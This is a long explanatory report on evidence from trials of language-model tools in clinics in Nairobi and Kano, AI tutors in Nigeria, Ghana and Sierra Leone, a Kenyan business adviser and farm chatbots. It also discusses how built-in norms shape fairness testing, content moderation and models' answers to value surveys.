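The reversal probably happened because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the officers in each group weren't spread evenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

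| | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 4 of 400 fail (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 fail (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 fail (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are in the clinic where failure is common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing results within each clinic. It also accounts for differences between officers, so that a few busy ones with many failures don't dominate the result.

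The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it isn't evidence of a benefit, since its range includes no effect and a slight harm. The tool's estimated effect was favourable in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that the group with the tool had eight more failures than the other group.

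### What the trial could have detected

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. By the usual formula, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken around 40,000 patients, more than four times as many. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in one group and 17 in the other, and a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in them. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a meaningful result would need about 139,000 patients.

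The trial rules out a large effect. It estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Most patients had infections and similar complaints, and almost all of them did fine over the next two weeks regardless of the quality of the notes.

It was also hard to show a gain at Penda, which already had regular audits and feedback for staff. Earlier computer reminders, along with other efforts, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings and could pick up habits from each other. The tool might do more in a clinic with weaker care, although such a clinic might lack the electronic records it connects to.

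The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the ratings were clearly better with the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the particular decisions that the trial tracked changed little. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% of those seen with the tool got antibiotics, compared with 79% of the others. The tool made no clear difference to malaria prescriptions, to the diagnosis of malnutrition in children or to the number of people starting treatment for high blood pressure.

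The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, though the trial was too small to find rare harms. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, not counting coaching or building and maintaining the system. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, perhaps because officers chose cheaper ones.

### Judging the notes and judging the patient

The Penda studies mostly relied on physicians who had never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) had a physician examine each patient in person. At two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. The worker examined the patient and wrote a plan and, after receiving the model's comments, a revised one. A physician then examined the same patient from scratch and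 provided the actual treatment, so neither plan affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated both plans without being told which was which.

Because of a software error, the physicians saw the original plan first in all the early visits. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the 491 later visits for these ratings, and 450 of them had complete data.

The workers liked the advice and said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They changed the prescription for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about as many of the revised ones. The estimated improvement was 0.9 percentage points, and the data rule out an improvement much above four points. The revised plans were slightly less likely than the originals to leave out a needed medicine and slightly more likely to include an unnecessary test.

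Three academic physicians from Kano then reviewed the written records of 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each. Abaluck and colleagues picked patients whose original plan looked especially harmful or whose rating had changed a lot, so the 59 weren't typical. Their reviews still allow a comparison of how the two kinds of physician judged the same plans.

| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers, from the notes | Physicians who saw the patient |
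| --- | --- | --- |
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | 16 points lower | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Original plans that risked lasting harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after the model's advice | 8 points lower | 7 points lower (could be chance) |
| How much more often they judged the revised plan the less harmful | 25 points | −7 points (could be chance) |

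With so few patients, the physicians' ratings are imprecise. The two groups differ little on lasting harm and most on which plan they preferred. Abaluck and colleagues trace this mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model's advice was for the workers to do more. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger, while the physicians on site may have known that the patient had come about something else or wouldn't keep taking the tablets.

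The prompt in Kano included an instruction to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of serious heart trouble. But the published example of the model's advice begins with a blood pressure of 163/107. This was sensible, because the worker was about to prescribe a painkiller that can raise blood pressure further. It shows, though, that an instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee what the model will emphasise.

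### The laboratory results

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, regardless of the plans. The physicians in the last column examined the same patients.

| | Worker alone | Worker with the model | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria tests ordered | 364 | 334 | 147 |
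| Malaria cases these would have caught, out of 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urine infection tests ordered | 31 | 46 | 15 |
| Infections these would have caught, out of 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia tests ordered | 48 | 75 | 22 |
| Anaemia cases these would have caught, out of 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The model saved 30 malaria tests, which was useful in the dry season, when few people have malaria. It also led to 42 extra tests for the other two conditions, which found two more cases, though the original plans had missed 58. The tests are cheap (a urine test costs about 50 cents), so some of the extra ones might still be worthwhile, but the model evidently couldn't identify the patients who needed them. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions didn't change significantly.

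The one malaria case that dropped out did so because of a misunderstanding. The model's advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

The table also shows that the physicians would have missed 45 of the 49 people with anaemia. Abaluck and colleagues often use the physician's plan as the standard, for example when they ask whether a suggestion moved the worker closer to it. Some suggestions that moved the worker further from that plan may therefore have been right.

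### Which advice staff follow

In Kano, the workers hardly filtered out the model's bad advice, although a common argument for these tools is that a clinician will do so before it reaches the patient. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The workers followed about 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second.

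The results from Penda look worse. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to click to see the model's advice. Physicians judged that the model had recommended something potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians followed that advice fully or partly in 67 of those visits (58%). When their own notes contained a risk that the model could have helped remove, they reduced it only 22% of the time. A follow-up found that none of the patients came to harm.

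These two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician follows harmful advice of this kind by carrying on as planned, whereas following helpful advice means changing the plan, perhaps in front of the patient. Part of the difference is therefore probably that clinicians prefer their own first idea, which should also affect how they respond to a senior colleague's comments. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. The advice reduced a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice ended up in the notes in 67.

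Officers paid more attention to the later version of AI Consult. In the randomised trial, the family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases, presumably because they themselves would have followed the advice in full.

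During Penda's first month with the new version, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The pop-ups weren't yet reliably visible, and Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them.

### What the notes leave out

The model receives only what the health worker typed, so it lacks anything the worker didn't ask, notice or write down. Suppose a worker records "headache for two days" and doesn't check whether the patient's neck is stiff, a sign of meningitis. The model may suggest a better painkiller and a follow-up visit. Someone reviewing the notes later will see a plan that suits a headache and rate it well. Only a person who examines the patient can see that the plan is wrong. Reviewers who rely on the notes therefore tend to miss the same information the model lacks,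 which probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of physician in Kano.

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether missing information explained the model's poor advice. They kept each worker's plan but replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's, then asked the model for advice again. Suggestions about laboratory tests that matched the physician's choices rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that moved away from them fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The model's suggestions about medicines hardly changed, and it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved away from the physician's plan. So missing information explains only part of the problem, though the physicians' notes were probably incomplete too.

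The model also misreads information in the notes. At Penda, it took "FGC", clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Reviewers found errors like these, or invented content, in 3.4% of the visits.

Even brief notes can sometimes be enough for the tool to catch a problem. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. The tool flagged the high heart rate recorded in his notes and advised Njeri to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Penda also set the tool to show a red alert whenever vital signs such as temperature were missing. Alerts that send the clinician back to the patient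 make up for missing information in the notes better than alerts that only correct the plan.

Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a presentation on the Kano study, observe that frontline providers in many countries have no records for a model to read. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes one alternative, a free phone line that lets health workers ask a language model questions without a computer, smartphone or internet connection. The worker still decides what to tell the model, and the line will have to understand Nigerian speech.

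### Would newer models do better?

All four studies used models that are old by late 2026.

| Study | Period | Model | How the health worker got advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penda safety review (Agweyu and colleagues) | July–September 2024 | GPT-4o | By clicking a button |
| Penda rollout (Korom and colleagues) | January–April 2025 | GPT-4o | Automatically |
| Penda randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | April–July 2025 | GPT-4o | Automatically |
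| Kano (Abaluck and colleagues) | January–May 2025 | o1-mini | After writing a first plan |

The Kano study used a small model from September 2024, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public list of economics trials. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors, and a newer model would probably make fewer poor suggestions. That could matter a good deal in Kano, where a third of the suggestions departed from the physician's plan. Penda had less room for improvement, because reviewers already approved of 92% of the red alerts. Clinicians could still ignore a better model's warnings, and treatment failure would be just as rare as before. Penda also prefers quick answers to more careful ones, because advice is little use once the patient has left.

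Researchers could learn more from a trial of a newer model by enrolling patients for whom the effect of a better decision can be measured during the study. High blood pressure is a good candidate because clinics can measure it cheaply and see within a few months whether treatment is working. It is also the condition for which the academics in Kano saw the most benefit from the model's advice, while the physicians on site saw little.

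## Do AI tutors and advisers work in schools, businesses and farms?

AI tutors have raised pupils' test scores in three African trials, a clearer success than language models have had in clinics. An AI business adviser in Kenya had no detectable effect on average, but it seems to have hurt weaker businesses and may have helped stronger ones. Farmers say they like AI advice services, but no trial has yet reported whether these improve harvests.

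The contrast with clinics comes partly from what researchers can measure. Most patients in the Nairobi trial would have recovered whatever the software did, but a pupil who can't add fractions in October probably still can't in December without being taught.

### Three tutoring trials

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about 15 practised English after school with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils in Ghana used through WhatsApp. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers a trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils used Google's Gemini in maths lessons from October to December 2025. The table gives the gains in standard deviations.

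| | Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | Ghana (Henkel and colleagues) | Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils in the results | 759 in 9 public schools | 477 in 11 private schools | 1,423 in 12 government-supported schools |
| Time with the tutor | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school | Two half-hours a week in a study period | Half of all maths lessons for eight weeks |
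| Devices | One computer between two | Phones that the schools provided | One tablet or computer between two |
| Imported | Copilot | International learning standards | Gemini |
| Local | National curriculum, Nigerian names and customs in the prompts, teachers in the room | A tutor built by the schools' own network, teachers on hand for technical problems | Lessons and opening prompts by the teachers, who led the class |
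| Comparison group | Ordinary classes, no extra sessions | Ordinary classes, study period without Rori | Ordinary maths lessons throughout |
| Gain | 0.31 overall, 0.24 in English | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which implies that a typical pupil in a poorer country gains only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The number of years is large partly because pupils learn so slowly in ordinary lessons.

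The Nigerian result probably overstates what the chatbot added. The tutoring group could attend 18 extra hours of supervised English and the comparison group got none, so a teacher with a textbook might have achieved some of the same gain. The final test also included questions about AI and digital skills, which gave an advantage to pupils who had just spent six weeks using Copilot. Pupils offered tutoring also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which is better evidence because it covered the whole year's syllabus.

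Many pupils in Benin City missed the final test, 36% of those offered tutoring and 50% of the others. De Simone and colleagues estimated how much this imbalance could have distorted the result, and the gain stayed above zero. But when they left out the largest school, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations, and the remaining gain could be due to chance. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that every further session helps as much as the last, which a six-week trial can't show.

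In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues randomised whole schools, five with Rori and six without, but calculated the result as though they had randomised each pupil. Pupils in the same school share teachers and timetables, so 477 pupils in 11 schools provide less information than 477 pupils picked separately. The usual correction multiplies the margin of error by

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of pupils per school, here about 43, and ρ measures how alike pupils in the same school are. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the plan for a follow-up study, puts ρ at 0.09 for these schools, so the margin of error roughly doubles (√(1 + 42 × 0.09) ≈ 2.2). Pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions out of 35 and the others by 2.1. With the correction, the plausible range for that three-question difference runs from about zero to six.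 This is only approximate, because ρ describes the pupils' scores before the trial rather than their improvement.

The Sierra Leone trial has the strongest design. Gemini replaced ordinary maths lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the gain. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The plausible range for the gain is still wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, and Google was testing its own product. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 and grade 7 pupils lost about 0.08, though the grade 7 result comes from only 16 classes.

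Secondary schools in Nigeria and Sierra Leone teach in English, so language caused less trouble there than benchmarks for African languages might suggest. Still, one teacher in Sierra Leone said pupils who read poorly were calling for help from all over the room. Another watched Gemini explain the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language.

The effect of a chatbot on learning also depends on how pupils use it. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Turkey in which a chatbot harmed later learning when pupils relied on it for answers, while a version with protective prompts did better. In Benin City, Copilot was prompted to act as a tutor. In Sierra Leone, conversations in which pupils mainly wanted the answer made up only 5% of the total by volume, and about three-quarters of Gemini's messages were guiding questions.

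FutureEd's *From the Field* describes another Turkish trial, with 193 teachers at a private school chain. Their AI assistant followed the national curriculum, but they mostly used it to write notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons less interesting and enjoyable than other pupils did. This fits a wider review, *Education Technology* by Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025), which concludes that results depend much more on how schools use a tool than on which one they buy.

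### A business adviser with opposite effects

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya through Facebook adverts. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. A randomly chosen group got free use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the others got a business guide written for small firms in developing countries. Both groups got regular reminders to use what they were given.

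The researchers used an imported model but spent four months building the adviser and testing it with users, including Kenyan business owners. Their prompt described the kind of business the adviser would serve. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest family, friends or a *chama* (an informal cooperative) rather than venture capital.

The adviser's estimated average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.06 to 0.16. As planned before the trial, the researchers split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. The weaker half did about 8% worse with the adviser than without it. The stronger half did about 15% better, though that gain could be chance (P = 0.07). There is stronger evidence that the adviser affected the two halves differently (P = 0.013).

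The 2024 draft suggested that the gap arose because weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, add that weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out.

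This explanation is plausible. A shopkeeper with thin margins who follows a suggestion to cut prices could lose money on every sale. Health workers in Kano also followed the model's good and bad suggestions about equally often. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the gap itself.

### Farmers like the advice, but does it help?

The evidence on farm advice is much weaker. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users of FarmerChat by phone. 96% said the advice had improved their way of farming, and 78% said their season had been "much better" because of it. The survey had no comparison group, so good rain could explain some of these answers. The users also weren't typical farmers, since 51% had been to university or a polytechnic and only 28% were women.

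As a useful check within the survey, the research company 60 Decibels asked farmers what they had done after their last question and compared this with the app's reply. Two-thirds said they had acted or made a decision because of the reply, but only 49% of the actions matched it even partly. This suggests that roughly a third of users did something the app had recommended.

Farmers also can't always afford to follow advice, even when it is right. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services, including FarmerChat, in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The services add local farming guidance and weather data to general language models, and usually translate each question into English and the answer back into Swahili or Hindi. In a survey of over 800 users, half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they lacked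 the money or couldn't get supplies such as seed. A third of users didn't find the information easy to understand, and this was more common among those with less schooling.

Trials now under way could show whether farmers benefit. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that will run until March 2027. A second trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, will run until the end of 2027 (AEA RCT Registry, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*).

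An older phone service in Odisha, India, is a useful benchmark for AI farm advisers. It sent farmers a weekly message with local advice and offered a hotline to local agronomists. In 2021 it cost $0.70 per farmer a year, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, a randomised study of rice farmers in India, found that harvests rose modestly on average and by up to 9% in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather. The weekly messages reached farmers who would never have thought to ask a question, which a chatbot that waits for questions can't do.

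### Does technology only amplify what is already there?

These uneven results fit the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama's argument, in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), that technology multiplies the abilities and intentions that people and institutions already have. If a university researcher and a poor farmer each had 24 hours to raise money for charity using identical computers with internet access, the researcher would raise far more because of better education, contacts and confidence.

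Toyama gives three reasons why technology tends to widen gaps. Richer people have more access to it, better-educated people can do more with it, and people differ in what they want to do with it. If this is right, technology can't make up for a missing teacher or a badly run health service, and projects should support organisations that already work well.

If technology amplifies what pupils and schools already bring, each pupil's gain should be roughly in proportion to that, rather than about the same for everyone. The Sierra Leone results look more like amplification. They imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average in maths, and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. In Benin City, pupils with better marks or from better-off homes also gained more.

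Other results fit Toyama's argument less well. In Benin City, girls had started behind boys and gained more, though one low-scoring girls' school may account for this. The losses among weaker Kenyan businesses are harder to explain, because multiplying a small ability should give a small gain, not a loss. Toyama does allow for harm, for instance where people have bad intentions, but these owners presumably wanted to make money. Telling good advice from bad seems to be a separate skill, and more advice can harm people who lack it.

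According to a reply to Toyama in Boston Review, rapid technological progress helped cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. That is a good reason not to dismiss technology, but the claim covers far more than computers, and a fall in poverty doesn't show that gaps between people narrowed.

The trials don't show whether AI can make up for missing capacity. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, and some teachers in the trial there said Gemini had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics, help their schools seem to have lacked. But the project also gave each school a monitor, who charged the devices and helped when the internet failed. Peru's laptops, which didn't raise test scores, came with much less support.

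### What the successful tutors had in common

All three tutors were used at fixed times in the school week, with a teacher in the room. Pupils didn't need their own device, the exercises followed a set curriculum, and outsiders regularly checked that the sessions were happening. In Heeks's terms, these arrangements narrowed the gaps in processes, staffing and other resources. The Kenyan business adviser was free, ran on a familiar app and had a local prompt, but each owner had to decide alone when to ask for advice and which advice to believe.

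None of the trials varied these conditions, so it isn't clear which of them matter most. The follow-up study of Rori planned to test it in government schools and other private schools without such close oversight. But the study could reliably detect only gains of about 0.49 standard deviations or more, and the gain in the first trial was 0.36. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, to test whether the gains hold across types of school. Henkel and colleagues estimate that Rori could cost as little as $5 per pupil a year for the model, phones and data, but that doesn't include paying people to visit the schools, which would raise the price if the gains depend on oversight.

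## What happens when built-in norms differ from local ones?

In the tutoring trials, pupils, teachers and governments all wanted better marks. People agree much less about what counts as hate speech, a decent video or a fair loan decision. When a system's makers and users disagree on such questions, the system can do exactly what its makers intended and its users can still think it misbehaves. In Heeks's model this is a gap in objectives and values.

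### How norms get into a system

Social media companies write some norms down as rules about what people may post, and train moderators to apply them. Companies can then use the moderators' decisions to train an automatic filter, so whoever wrote the moderators' instructions also shapes the filter. These instructions can be very specific. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports that one moderator who reviewed Arabic videos for TikTok had to measure how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed.

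Chatbots pick up norms less directly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how American norms in the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, may shift or overwrite the values in a text that the model reworks. Companies also ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Suppose a woman asks the invented maternity chatbot whether to give birth in hospital against her mother-in-law's wishes. One answer tells her that the decision is hers, and another suggests bringing the mother-in-law to the next check-up. Perhaps none of the raters has lived with a mother-in-law, but if 70% of them prefer the first answer, training may lead the chatbot to give it almost every time.

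Norms also affect how developers check their work. To test whether a system treats groups equally, they have to decide which groups to compare.

### Fairness tests built around American groups

Most research on fairness in AI has looked at race and gender, the two categories that dominate American debate. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), a Google Research team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had long worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. The interviewees described several ways a system could pass an American-style fairness test and still be unfair in India.

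A test that compares only men with women can't detect discrimination by caste or religion. Dalits, whom the caste system treats as the lowest, make up about 17% of Indians, and Muslims about 14%. A lender's software can disadvantage Dalits even without a field for caste, because a surname, occupation or neighbourhood can reveal it. These clues also work differently in India than in the United States, where a postcode often indicates race because of past segregation. An Indian postcode may contain both a slum and expensive houses. One interviewee said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

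Adding caste to the list of groups wouldn't solve the problem, because the records may describe the wrong person. Indian women often borrow phones, and male heads of household often answer surveys on women's behalf. Suppose a lending app approves 70% of the phone accounts that men use and 40% of those that women use, but women use 40 of every 100 accounts in men's names. The records would show an approval rate of 58% for "men" (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40) and 40% for "women", so the real gap of 30 points would look like 18.

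Women in one interviewee's research took out loans in male relatives' names, to avoid what they saw as bias against women, and then repaid them. A model trained on those records would attribute the women's reliability to the men.

The definition of fairness can differ too. A popular test called equal opportunity requires a system to select qualified people at the same rate in every group:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

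India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas of places for marginalised groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for training, of whom 200 are Dalits, and 40 of the Dalits and 400 of the others qualify on past exam results. If the software selects 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it picks 32 Dalits and 320 others. This passes the equal opportunity test because the selection rate for qualified people is the same in both groups, but Dalits get 9% of the places. A 20% reservation would give them about 70 places. The reasoning behind reservations is that poor exam results may come from centuries of exclusion.

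The interviewees were experts on discrimination, so their accounts show how a test can miss unfairness but not how often Indian systems are unfair. The study also dates from before chatbots became common, but its point about categories still applies to any system that makes decisions about Indians.

### Content rules written in one country

Elswah and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, studied how social media companies moderate posts in Kiswahili, Tamil, Quechua and the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. They interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

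American companies such as Meta and YouTube mostly apply one set of rules worldwide, and many of them come from American law and norms. North African moderators had to approve images that were immodest by local standards. Tamil speakers said platforms left up harassment based on caste because the American rules didn't mention caste. The Quechua rules were translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and some of the offensive phrases they listed meant little in Quechua.

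TikTok instead adapts some rules to each country or region. It allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. This approach is harder to apply, and moderators often forgot which version of a rule belonged to which place. Contractors also hired mostly Kenyans to moderate Kiswahili content, so many moderators applying Tanzania's rules didn't know the country well. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language and follows each country's laws. Its users seem satisfied, but a company with billions of posts might find this hard to copy.

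In the survey, 22% of Kiswahili users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 58% of Tamil users. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean better moderation, since platforms also remove less when they check fewer posts. Some people in the study posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because platforms often left Quechua unmoderated. Kiswahili has human moderators, but many other African languages have neither human nor automated moderation, according to Elswah in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*.

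### Was the rule wrong, or badly applied?

When a platform leaves up an insult in Kiswahili, its rules may permit the insult, or they may prohibit it but the software fails to recognize it. The platform needs a new rule in the first case and software that handles Kiswahili better in the second. To tell the cases apart, a tester can have native speakers write the same post in English and in the local language, submit both, and compare the decisions with the company's own rules.

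| English version | Local-language version | Likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision follows the rule | Decision breaks the rule | Poor language skills |
| Decision breaks the rule | Decision breaks the rule | Weak enforcement, little local knowledge, or other priorities |
| Decision follows the rule | Decision follows the rule, but local people object | The rule itself |

If the users' explanation is right, the harassment of Dalits belongs in the last row, because perfect Tamil wouldn't help a moderator whose rules omit caste. An example for the middle row comes from Kenya, where the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook before the 2022 election. Facebook's systems failed to detect hate speech in advertisements in both Kiswahili and English, according to *Kenya*, a statement by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. Poor Kiswahili can't explain the English failures,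 but poor local knowledge might, since a moderator in another country could read a Kenyan ethnic insult in plain English and not recognise it as an insult.

A lawsuit against Meta in Kenya suggests that local priorities may differ from built-in ones. Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, both Ethiopian, and the Kenyan organisation Katiba Institute filed it in December 2022, alleging that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022. Posts identified Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to the party fighting the government, and users called him a snake. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

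Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion piece critical of Meta, that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing posts because removal might hurt its user engagement metric. Ethiopian organisations that reported posts to Facebook also complained of complacency, and one said staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". If these accounts are right, better language software wouldn't have been enough, because people who understood the posts had already warned the company. The mismatch would be between the engagement Facebook was trying to maximise and what Ethiopians needed during a war.

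The court has not yet decided whether Meta is liable. Meta argued that it isn't registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to American courts. The High Court let the case proceed because a centre in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners sued. It also found the questions important enough for a special bench of judges. When Gathimba wrote on 11 November 2026, the court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence the next day.

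### Comparing models with surveys

Researchers also look for built-in norms by asking chatbots questions from public opinion surveys, usually the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 of its questions to four models, none of them the newest by late 2026. They compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States and 12 other countries, including Egypt, Morocco and Kenya.

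For questions with ordered options, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they measured

gap = Σ (share of people choosing an option × distance from that option to the model's answer)

where the distance between the two extreme options is 1. Suppose 60% of people strongly agree, 20% agree, 10% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that answers "strongly agree" has a gap of 0.23, and one that answers "disagree" has a gap of 0.50. No answer can score below 0.23, because a single answer can't match a divided public. The averages below are therefore less bad than they look.

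| Model | Asked in English, no country given | User says which country they are from | Model predicts a local person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Asking in the local language, without naming a country, hardly helped, and it widened Qwen's gap with local opinion. Poor language skills therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the mismatch. Three of the four models came closest to local opinion when Wedgwood and colleagues asked them to predict it, so the models evidently had some information about local views that they didn't use when answering a user. It isn't clear that they should use it, since a Moroccan who asks for an opinion may not want the average Moroccan's.

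The predictions improved most on religion and gender roles and least on trust in institutions. They also improved more for Egypt and Kenya than for Britain, where the models' usual answers needed less correction. Locally focused models did no better overall. Jais, a small model built for Arabic, moved slightly away from Arab opinion when predicting it, while all four general models moved closer. The locally focused models were much smaller than the general ones, so this doesn't show that local training is useless.

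Coverage of Africa is thin. The Kenyan answers come only from people interviewed in English, who may well have more schooling than other Kenyans. *SimBench* (2025) includes a better-suited survey, Afrobarometer, with 213 questions in 39 countries. Models may also predict opinion less well in poorer places. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) had models predict how willing people in 125 countries think others are to pay for climate action. The typical error was about five percentage points, but it was larger in poorer and less connected countries.

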